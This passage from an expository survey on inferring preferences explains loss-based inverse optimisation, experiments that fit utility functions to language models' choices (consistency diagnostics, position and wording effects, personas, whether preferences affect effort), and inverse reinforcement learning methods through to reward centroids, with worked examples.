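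Banzhaf's data come from a survey in which residents of the southern Appalachians chose between plans to repair forests and streams damaged by acid rain. The average household's willingness to pay for one set of improvements lay between $44 and $210. A mixed logit model gave $49, which is inside the range, but its precision comes from assumptions about tastes and noise that could not be checked against the survey data. The average error was about $0.75 in Banzhaf's model, where 97% of the observations needed no error, and $75 in the mixed logit. The errors in his model are small partly because his method chooses the utilities that minimise them.

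### Fitting an objective by minimising a loss

Inverse optimisation starts from a formula for the agent's objective with unknown parameters θ. The observer picks the θ that makes the observed decisions as close to optimal as possible, and a loss function defines "close". The loss can measure how far an observed decision is from the best decision, or how much worse it is under the fitted objective.

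The inconsistent shopper shows how much the choice of loss can matter. If utility is θ times the number of apples plus (1 − θ) times the number of loaves, the shopper should spend everything on whichever good gives more utility per unit of money, so no θ fits both (3, 1) and (1, 3).

| θ | Average distance from the nearest best bundle | Average utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.35 | 1.50 |
| 1/2 | 6.71 | 1.50 |
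| 2/3 | 3.35 | 1.50 |
| 3/4 | 3.91 | 1.94 |

Every value of θ from 1/3 to 2/3 is equally good when measured by utility, but when measured by distance, 1/3 and 2/3 are the best values and 1/2 is twice as bad. The distance jumps because at θ = 2/3 and prices (2, 1), every bundle on the budget line is optimal, including (3, 1), which the shopper bought. At a slightly lower θ, the only optimal bundle is seven loaves and no apples, which is far from (3, 1).

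These jumps make the distance loss hard to minimise. *Inverse Optimization* describes the problem as NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. But for convex problems with enough regularity, the average loss on the data converges to the lowest achievable value as noisy observations accumulate. Under further conditions that identify θ, the estimate also converges to the true parameters.

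The loss in objective value is much easier to compute. When the objective and constraints are linear, minimising it is a linear program. It lacks the same guarantee of convergence, but for linear problems the amount by which the average loss on new decisions can exceed that on the observed ones has a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. Minimising this loss also favours flat objectives, under which no decision is much worse than any other, so the observer again has to exclude total indifference, as the example does by making the two weights add up to 1.

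An observer who wants to forecast purchases has reason to care how far the chosen bundle is from the best one. But a nearly indifferent shopper can choose a bundle far from the best one and lose almost no utility, and a distance loss counts that as a large error. For this reason, Caradonna (2021), in *Preference Regression*, argues for measuring errors in utility, and proposes collecting the data this requires. The experimenter offers two options and asks how much of some standard good the subject would need along with the worse option to like it as much as the better one.

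For a subject with quasilinear utility, these amounts are utility differences, so they have to add up. If B is worth 3 more than A, and C is worth 4 more than B, then C must be worth 7 more than A. Suppose the subject says 10 instead. The least-squares fit changes each answer by 1, to 4, 5 and 9, which add up. The sum of the squared changes, 3, measures how badly quasilinear utility fits the answers. With repeated noisy answers, Caradonna's tests can determine whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce. Neither least squares nor random utility corrects for a bias that pushes every answer the same way.

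## Utility functions estimated from the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question a thousand times without fatigue or memory of its earlier answers, which makes it convenient to fit a utility function to its choices. But it never consumes the goods or spends the money it chooses, and a small change in the wording of a question can change its answer.

### Turning a model into a subject

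The experimenter describes a menu in text and tells the model to reply with only a label, such as A or B. Open questions work less well because, as *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, training teaches models to hedge when asked about their values. A forced choice gets an answer, but it does so even when the model has no preference.

A model's answers are partly random, so the experimenter usually asks each question several times and records how often the model chooses each option. Many models also favour the first option or a particular letter, so the experimenter asks again with the options swapped. If a model answers "A" every time in both orders, it has chosen each option half the time, and the experimenter treats the two as tied.

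In a budget task, the prompt states prices and an income, and the model divides the income between goods. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 such tasks in 2023, covering risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But the tasks had only two goods and few budgets, and a model can get a perfect score with a rule of thumb, such as always splitting the money equally between the two goods. Purchases made this way maximise the product of their quantities, so they satisfy GARP at any prices.

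Other experiments have no explicit prices. When the options are investments, the model accepts more risk to get a higher return. When they are events in the world, it gives up one event to get the other. In all of these tasks, what the model gives up exists only in the text, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) class their data in *Utility Engineering* as mostly stated preferences, not revealed ones.

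### Reading utility from the scores of answers

A language model writes in small units called tokens. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token at random, favouring those with higher scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the probabilities follow the logit formula, where utility is replaced by the token's score divided by the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more random as it increases. If a model's weights are public, the observer can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from choice frequencies, and knows the noise distribution because the software supplies it.

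But the formula holds for every prompt, including one that asks for the capital of France, so it isn't evidence that a model has preferences. For that, the scores would have to behave like utilities of the options when the menu changes. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models, seven of them with public weights, using portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the five models without public weights, they estimated most probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per menu. Each of their six diagnostics has a perfect score of 1.

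| Diagnostic | What it checks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with a label on the menu | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is more likely to be chosen | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Separate choices between pairs give a consistent ranking | 0.86 to 1.00 |
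| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, it passes through a tie | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

A value of 0.92 on the last diagnostic means the odds change by a factor of about 1.2, and a value of 0.12 means they change by a factor of about 15. The formula wouldn't allow any change if the portfolios' scores were fixed, so the scores of the two original portfolios must have shifted when the third appeared.

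To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fit the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. They assume that the score gap between two portfolios is κ times the gap in V. All twelve models turned out to be risk averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114.

Suppose a safe portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 25%. The risky one has higher utility if β is below 4/589, or about 0.0068. For Qwen 3 (14B), with β = 0.0033 and κ = 0.63, the score gap is 1.30 in favour of the risky portfolio, so the model should choose it 79% of the time. Ministral 3 (8B), with β = 0.0114 and κ = 0.10, should choose the safe one 57% of the time.

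These predictions leave out the position effect. On the menus used for estimation, Qwen 3 (14B) gave the first option an average bonus of 1.38, slightly more than the 1.30 that separates the two portfolios. It should therefore favour whichever portfolio comes first, by 0.08 if that is the safe one and by 2.68 if it is the risky one. Halving the difference between these numbers removes the bonus and recovers the 1.30 preference for the risky portfolio. The estimate is sound, but forecasts of the model's answer to a single prompt will often be wrong if they use β alone.

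Position matters more when the options are closer in value. Across the seven open models, position alone decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those that required trading return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios with equal estimated utility.

### Installing a known utility function

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a utility function they chose, which made it possible to compare an estimated utility function with the true one. An observer can't do this with people. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap implied by the chosen β and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. They then estimated β from menus not used in training.

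| Installed β | Estimated β | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.994 |

Buchanan and Foster report 95% confidence intervals that narrowly exclude both installed values, although they state that both values lie within them. The errors are still tiny compared with the differences between models, so the method works when the model has a utility function of the assumed form.

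A utility function can also fit well when the model's choices violate independence. An earlier version of the training produced a model with the right β, 0.0001, and an R² of 0.9997, but it scored only 0.36 on independence. That score corresponds to a worse third portfolio changing the odds between the other two by a factor of more than four. The fit used only choices between two portfolios, so it couldn't detect this. The final version of the training also penalised the model for reacting to swapped labels, for cyclic preferences and for letting a worse option change the odds between the others, and the independence score rose to 0.95.

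### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews proposes using such penalties much more widely. A developer could generate budget tasks, collect the model's answers and penalise the model by 1 minus the efficiency index. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with one another. By Afriat's theorem, a model that satisfies GARP can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same answers. The index can miss a violation when there are ties, but Andrews proves that ties have probability zero if prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget.

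Andrews would keep the model in one role within each batch of tasks, since an economist and a retired farmer may want different things. Changing its answer when a task is reworded counts against the model. A similar penalty applies to inconsistent probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone who bets against both at those odds makes a sure profit of 0.05 per unit staked.

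*Revealed Rationality* contains no experiment. Andrews stresses that a consistent model can still have terrible aims. For example, a model that spends every budget entirely on bread would get no penalty.

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) provides experimental evidence for a related idea. Its model, Chronos-2, forecasts time series and is not a language model, and the choices are people's. Aguiar and Kashaev created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each facing 50 lists of prices for three goods. For each list, a program drew a random division of the budget and kept it only if it was consistent with GARP given the shopper's earlier purchases. This let them sample from a very wide range of utility functions without specifying any of them.

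After training on these shoppers, Chronos-2 was given 35 choices by each of 154 people in an investment experiment and predicted their next ones. Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP themselves. Training reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles by 31% for the next choice, from 20.5 to 14.1, and by 17 to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

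It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev compare the trained model with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses, but not with a version trained on shoppers who keep to their budgets and otherwise choose at random. Such a version would also learn that spending always adds up to 100 and that a price rise means fewer units for the same money.

### Utilities for states of the world

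Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones to ask about. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) later applied the method to only 144 scenarios, so it could test all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

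The random utility model here has normal noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained cycles. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes in larger models. Linear formulas applied to a model's internal activations could also predict its choices, and did so better in larger models.

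The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, a·ln N + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country, and used it to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A tenfold rate requires a Δb of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 0.46 when a = 0.2. A large exchange rate may therefore reflect only a slight preference for one country if the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives.

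### Harder tests of the same fit

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the basic finding in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted the same kind of utility model to the choices of seven newer language models in four areas, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fit.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of statements is too easy. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote six variants of each, three progressively worse and three progressively better. Models then chose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 outside statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some statement should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to it, so the win rate should never fall as the outcome improves.

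On average, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves passed, with pass rates ranging from 10.1% for a base model without further training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time when comparing them directly, but their choices between those versions and outside statements often didn't reflect this ranking.

A curve fails the test if it has even one small dip among its seven win rates, though curves that never fall still accounted for 93% of the variation on average. A flat curve passes, however, and the average curve for Opus 4.6, the top scorer, was nearly flat. The results undermine the idea that consistency simply grows with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1%. Letting models reason before answering raised the score for every size of GPT-5.4, by 17 to 33 percentage points,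 but lowered it for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The failures may come from a mixture of several rankings rather than from noise around one utility function. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models repeated answers this way. Such a mixture can mislead an observer. Suppose a model uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. No single set of average utilities with independent noise can reproduce this cycle.

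Numerical answers have a similar problem. When an AI agent acts for someone, it may ask a language model how much that person would pay for a flight or a hotel room, and fit a utility function to the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found that their answers departed from even the best-fitting utility function by large and persistent amounts.

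### Wording and personas

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, and when questions contained typing errors, were rephrased or had different option labels. Placing the question after a long software task also made little difference. This is good evidence that the utilities don't depend on one particular prompt. But a correlation over a varied list depends mostly on outcomes with very different utilities, such as saving a child and receiving a parrot, so it can stay high even if preferences between outcomes with similar utilities reverse.

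Close choices do depend on wording in some models. Buchanan and Foster repeated their estimates of risk aversion with the same portfolios in a compact table and in more neutral sentences:

| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
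| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

The dividing line between choosing the safe portfolio and the risky one was 0.0068. Ministral and Llama fell on the safe side with the original wording and on the risky side with either of the other two wordings. Gemma's attitude to risk hardly changed, so no single conclusion about stability applies to all language models. When four of the models were asked to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position effect grew in size in all four.

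A persona can change much more than a model's attitude to risk. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 (70B) answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Andrews cites a 2025 result by Wen that giving a model an expert role, such as economist, substantially reduces its compliance with GARP. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's deployment context also changes its measured preferences.

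Consistency also varies with the subject. With reasoning on, the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from.

### Do the choices predict what a model does?

The case for stable values depends on how much the fitted utilities explain beyond the answers used to fit them. They predict choices between new pairs of options, remain similar when the questions are translated, and can be partly predicted from a model's internal activations. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

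Someone who thinks the choices reflect the prompt can accept all of this. A model trained on human writing has learned which outcomes people usually call better, and will give similar answers whenever it is asked for that judgement. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that shared training data explains why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. On this view, the default assistant is one more persona, with utilities as consistent as those of the simulated politicians. The two accounts differ most clearly about what the model does when nobody asks it to choose.

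Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer, using essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told a model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in the model's fitted ranking. Other models then compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

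The models could have done better work, since what they produced after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against what they produced with the ordinary prompt. They also responded to some consequences, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated consequence. But the ranking fitted to their choices had no detectable effect on the quality of their work.

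This result counts against treating the fitted utilities as goals that drive everything a model does. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because a translator who works equally hard for every client may still like some clients more than others. Preferences may instead affect behaviour other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Neither advice nor translation requires a model to pursue an outcome over many steps, so these experiments don't show whether an agent with tools and a long task would steer towards the outcomes it ranks highest.

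## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

Many choices change which options come next. For example, a driver who pulls into the left lane may miss the exit on the right. To infer what such an agent wants, an observer has to consider where each action leads as well as its immediate reward. This is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists study it as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two fields independently arrived at similar mathematics.

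### States, actions and values

At each step of a sequential decision problem, the agent is in some state and takes an action. Transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and the action, give the chance of each next state. In the simplest version, the agent gains a reward R(s) for each step it spends in state s. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. A policy gives an action for every state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows that policy.

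Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. In either state, the agent can stay or move to the other. The observer sees the agent always go to B and stay there.

An agent in B gains R(B) at every step, so V(B) = R(B) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R(B). An agent in A gains R(A) once and is in B from then on, so V(A) = R(A) + 0.9 × 10R(B) = R(A) + 9R(B).

If this policy is optimal, being in B next must be at least as good as being in A next. That requires 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer learns only this inequality, so the rewards of B and A could be 1 and 0, 1,000 and 999, or both zero.

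### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterise all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. The observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the rewards.

Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV. This is a system of linear equations with the solution

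V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. Now suppose the agent takes a different action a once and then returns to its policy. It gains the same reward R(s) in the current state either way, so the deviation matters only through the next state. The policy is therefore optimal only if, from every state, its own action leads to a next state with at least as high an expected value as a does. If P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, the condition is

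(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Checking single deviations is enough to show that a policy is optimal. If none of them helps, the policy's value function V satisfies Bellman's equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the best that any action can achieve there. Rawat and Rust explain that this equation has only one solution, so V must be the value of an optimal policy.

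Each inequality is linear in R because everything else in it is a known number. With 100 states and five actions, there are 400 inequalities in 100 unknowns. The two-state example has one inequality for each state, and both reduce to R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities make up the feasible reward set.

Afriat's inequalities are also linear, so in both cases the solutions form a convex set and not a single point.

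Afriat's inequalities have no solution when the data violate GARP, but zero reward always satisfies Ng and Russell's, so theirs can't be used to test whether an agent is maximising anything. For example, a commuter who moves back and forth between A and B forever passes, although this behaviour is optimal only if the two states have equal rewards. Krishnamurthy counts the ability to test for maximisation as one advantage of the revealed preference approach. Two others are that the observer can probe the agent by changing its budget, and that the options can be quantities instead of a finite list of actions. Afriat's inequalities also require only a list of purchases and prices, whereas Ng and Russell's require the agent's action in every state and the transition probabilities for every action.

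### The widest margin

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed actions look best by the widest margin. In the version that *Inverse Optimization* gives, the observer maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, observed action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The second sum penalises large rewards, and λ is the weight on this penalty. The objective favours simple reward functions in which few states matter.

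In the two-state example, going to B is worth 0.9(R(B) − R(A)) more than going to A from either state, so the objective is 1.8(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). As with the maximum-margin solution of Afriat's inequalities, the observer also has to fix a scale, here by keeping both rewards between −1 and 1. If λ is below 1.8, the objective is highest at R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1. If λ is above 1.8, it is highest when both rewards are zero, which is the uninformative answer the method was meant to avoid. The observer has no basis in the agent's behaviour for preferring one λ over another.

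### Matching features

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to do as well as the agent, not to find the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something, but that the weights are unknown. For each policy, they add up the discounted amount of each feature that the agent experiences. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are.

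If the features are being in A and being in B, an agent that starts in A and always goes to B has totals of 1 and 9. The algorithm finds a policy with matching totals as follows:

1. Start with any policy, such as always going to A, which has totals of 10 and 0.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, for which the agent's totals beat those of every policy found so far by the widest margin. Here they are −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B, and the margin is 12.7.
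3. Compute the best policy for these weights and add it to the collection. Here it is always going to B.
4. Repeat until the margin is below a chosen tolerance. Here it is now zero.

Sometimes the algorithm can match the agent's totals only by mixing policies. The commuter who starts in A has totals of 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. The algorithm can match these by choosing once, at random, either to move to B and stay there (probability 0.53) or to stay in A (probability 0.47). This mixture never alternates between A and B as the commuter does, but it earns as much on average under any reward that depends only on the state.

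Abbeel and Ng prove that a limited number of recorded paths is enough to come close to the expert's performance. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an error of up to 5% of the highest possible value and a 5% risk of failure, their guarantee requires about 400,000 paths. In tests on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the algorithm came close after only a few sampled paths. It needed far fewer than a program that repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere, because a reward function also implies what to do in cells that the expert never visited.

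They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate every style, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The weights it found generally made sense, but Abbeel and Ng warn that nothing guarantees this. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The stated style implied no preference between the right and left lanes, but the fitted weights were −0.51 for the right and −0.28 for the left.

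### Bayesian IRL

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping many possible rewards and weighting them by probability. The observer starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β). Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and β measures how random the agent's choices are. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rewards under which the observed actions were likely.

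In the two-state example with β = 1, the agent goes to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9(R(B) − R(A)))). If the rewards are 1 for B and −1 for A, ten moves to B in a row have a probability of about 22%. If both rewards are zero, the probability is about 0.1%. So under this model, unlike under Ng and Russell's inequalities, the moves can be evidence against indifference. If the prior is uniform over both rewards between −1 and 1, their posterior means after the ten moves are about 0.62 for B and −0.62 for A.

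These numbers depend on β, the range of the prior, and the assumption that an indifferent agent chooses at random instead of, say, always going to B out of habit.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies can have the same feature totals, as the commuter and the coin flipper do. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match the totals. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the totals. For the commuter's totals, the result is an agent that goes to B with probability 0.53 at every step.

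In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, when the outcomes of actions are certain, the probability of each path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward can be estimated by maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed paths most probable. A later version, maximum causal entropy, also handles random outcomes. Its agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, and its choice probabilities follow the logit formula with long-run value in place of utility.

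Rawat and Rust show that a model economists had used since the 1980s gives the same probabilities. In that model, the agent responds to passing influences on its utility that the observer can't see, and it never randomises. The observer therefore can't tell from the choice probabilities whether the agent values randomness or has information the observer lacks.

If the agent goes to B 90% of the time and λ = 1, then R(B) − R(A) = ln(9)/0.9, or about 2.44. If it always goes to B, the estimate grows without limit, as in any logit model when the agent always chooses the same option.

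### Adversarial methods

By 2016, researchers were using neural networks to represent rewards. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes two methods from this period. Guided cost learning combines maximum entropy with a neural network for the reward and a policy that learns from samples. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the learner to visit each state, and take each action there, as often as the expert does.

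GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the learner to fool the classifier. If the learner stays in A, for instance, the classifier can easily distinguish it from an expert who always goes to B, so the learner has to change. Once the two behave identically, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its output is the same for every pair, so it contains no useful reward function. In 2018, Fu and colleagues designed an adversarial method to recover a reward that depends less on the environment in which the expert acted.

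### Current methods

Versions of maximum entropy are still widely used, often under the name soft Q-learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million trips. Their reward function had 360 million parameters and improved a measure of route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

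According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most IRL algorithms alternate between two steps, typically updating the reward and finding the best policy for it. The second step is slow because it requires solving a whole decision problem each time. In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller avoided this by first estimating the agent's policy from how often it chose each action. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can then solve a few systems of linear equations once instead of solving the decision problem again for every candidate reward.

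Some recent methods also avoid the loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward only at the final stage. In simulated mazes and robot-arm kitchen tasks, learners trained on its rewards performed best or nearly best in most settings.

Another approach keeps the whole feasible set of rewards for as long as possible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* to learn from several imperfect agents. For each agent, the observer sets an upper bound on how far its policy falls short of the best one. Each bound adds a linear inequality, so every new agent either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. From the remaining rewards, they choose the one under which the agents outperform a poor baseline policy by the most.

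Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each of 20 agents knew how to use only one portal. Maximum entropy tends to assign high rewards to whatever agents do most often, but only one agent knew the right action at any given portal. They measured how far the policy that was best under the true reward fell short of optimal under each recovered reward. As the number of agents rose from one to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

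A constant reward would have a shortfall of zero, since every policy is optimal under it. A second experiment is more informative because it penalises constant rewards. Five simulated agents each used one arithmetic tool correctly and the other four incorrectly, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. It ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time when trained with the new method and 32% with maximum entropy. A constant reward would have scored 50%. Both experiments supplied the limits on the agents' shortfalls, which an observer of real people would have to guess.

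### Copying an agent and predicting it elsewhere

An observer may want to copy the agent's behaviour in the setting where it was seen, or to work out what the agent would want in new circumstances. If the agent always goes to B, a learner that maximises any reward with R(B) above R(A) will copy it, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 999. The observer can also skip the reward and train a program to predict the agent's action in each state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the goal of IRL in terms of copying, as finding a reward that leads to similar behaviour when a learner maximises it.

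New circumstances can make the size of the difference matter. Suppose the agent is in A and now has to pay a one-off toll, in the same units as the rewards, to cross to B. Staying in A forever is worth 10R(A), and crossing is worth R(A) + 9R(B) minus the toll. Crossing is therefore worthwhile if the toll is less than 9(R(B) − R(A)). The observer has only seen the agent cross for free, and each rule for choosing a reward implies a different limit:

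| Rule | R(B) − R(A) | Highest toll worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian average after ten moves | 1.25 | 11 |
| Feature matching | 1.41 | 12.7 |
| Widest margin, with λ below 1.8 | 2 | 18 |
| Maximum entropy | no limit | no limit |

All five rewards are consistent with the agent always going to B when crossing was free. The differences in the last column come from the range of the prior, the length of the weight vector, the limits on the rewards and the assumed randomness of choice. If the true difference were 0.1, the agent would refuse any toll above 0.9, and every rule except zero reward would greatly overestimate what it would pay.

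Economists usually want to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so past data contain little evidence of how people behave under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, simulated other rates, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such forecasts rest on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the original data. Rawat and Rust warn that if an economist fixes the reward of one action in each state at the wrong level, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

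### Acting on the average reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what to do in new circumstances when the observer has no further information about the reward. They divide earlier methods into three groups. The first picks one reward from the feasible set and acts as if it were true. The second picks the policy that minimises the largest shortfall over all the rewards in the set. The third minimises the average shortfall.

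In the toll example, suppose the observer knows only that both rewards are between −1 and 1 and that R(B) ≥ R(A). Crossing wastes at most the toll, while staying forgoes at most 18 minus the toll, so the second approach is to cross when the toll is below 9. If all possible pairs of rewards are equally likely, R(B) exceeds R(A) by 2/3 on average, so the third approach is to cross when the toll is below 6.

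Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, which is also convenient because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The policy with the smallest average shortfall is therefore the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid of the set.

The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual choice, equal weight for every reward between −1 and 1, can favour some policies over others. We can see this in the two-state example if we let the rewards depend on the action as well as the state, and draw all four at random from this range. Always going to A is optimal for about 34% of the draws, and so is always going to B. Moving back and forth is optimal for 29%, and staying put in whichever state the agent starts in for 3%. Staying put is rarely optimal because, unless the two rewards for staying are nearly equal, an agent that starts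 in the worse state usually does better by moving to the other and staying there.

They remove this bias by limiting the values that rewards lead to instead of the rewards themselves. Each fixed policy, meaning one without random choices, then has the same total weight. With this weighting, the centroid has a simple formula for each of three models of the agent:

| Assumption about the agent | Average reward for action a in state s, up to scale |
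|---|---|
| It always acts optimally | 1 if the agent took a in s, 0 if it took another action there |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a given s) |
| Bayesian IRL | ln π(a given s) minus the highest such logarithm in s |

Here π(a given s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The first row applies to states that the agent visited, and the other two rows assume that it visits every state.

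The first formula needs little data. If the agent visits each of 20 states on at least one path in ten, about 60 sufficiently long paths are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. The guarantee for maximum entropy is much weaker. With 20 states and five actions, each taken at least 5% of the time, it requires about 26 million paths to estimate every logarithm to within 0.1.

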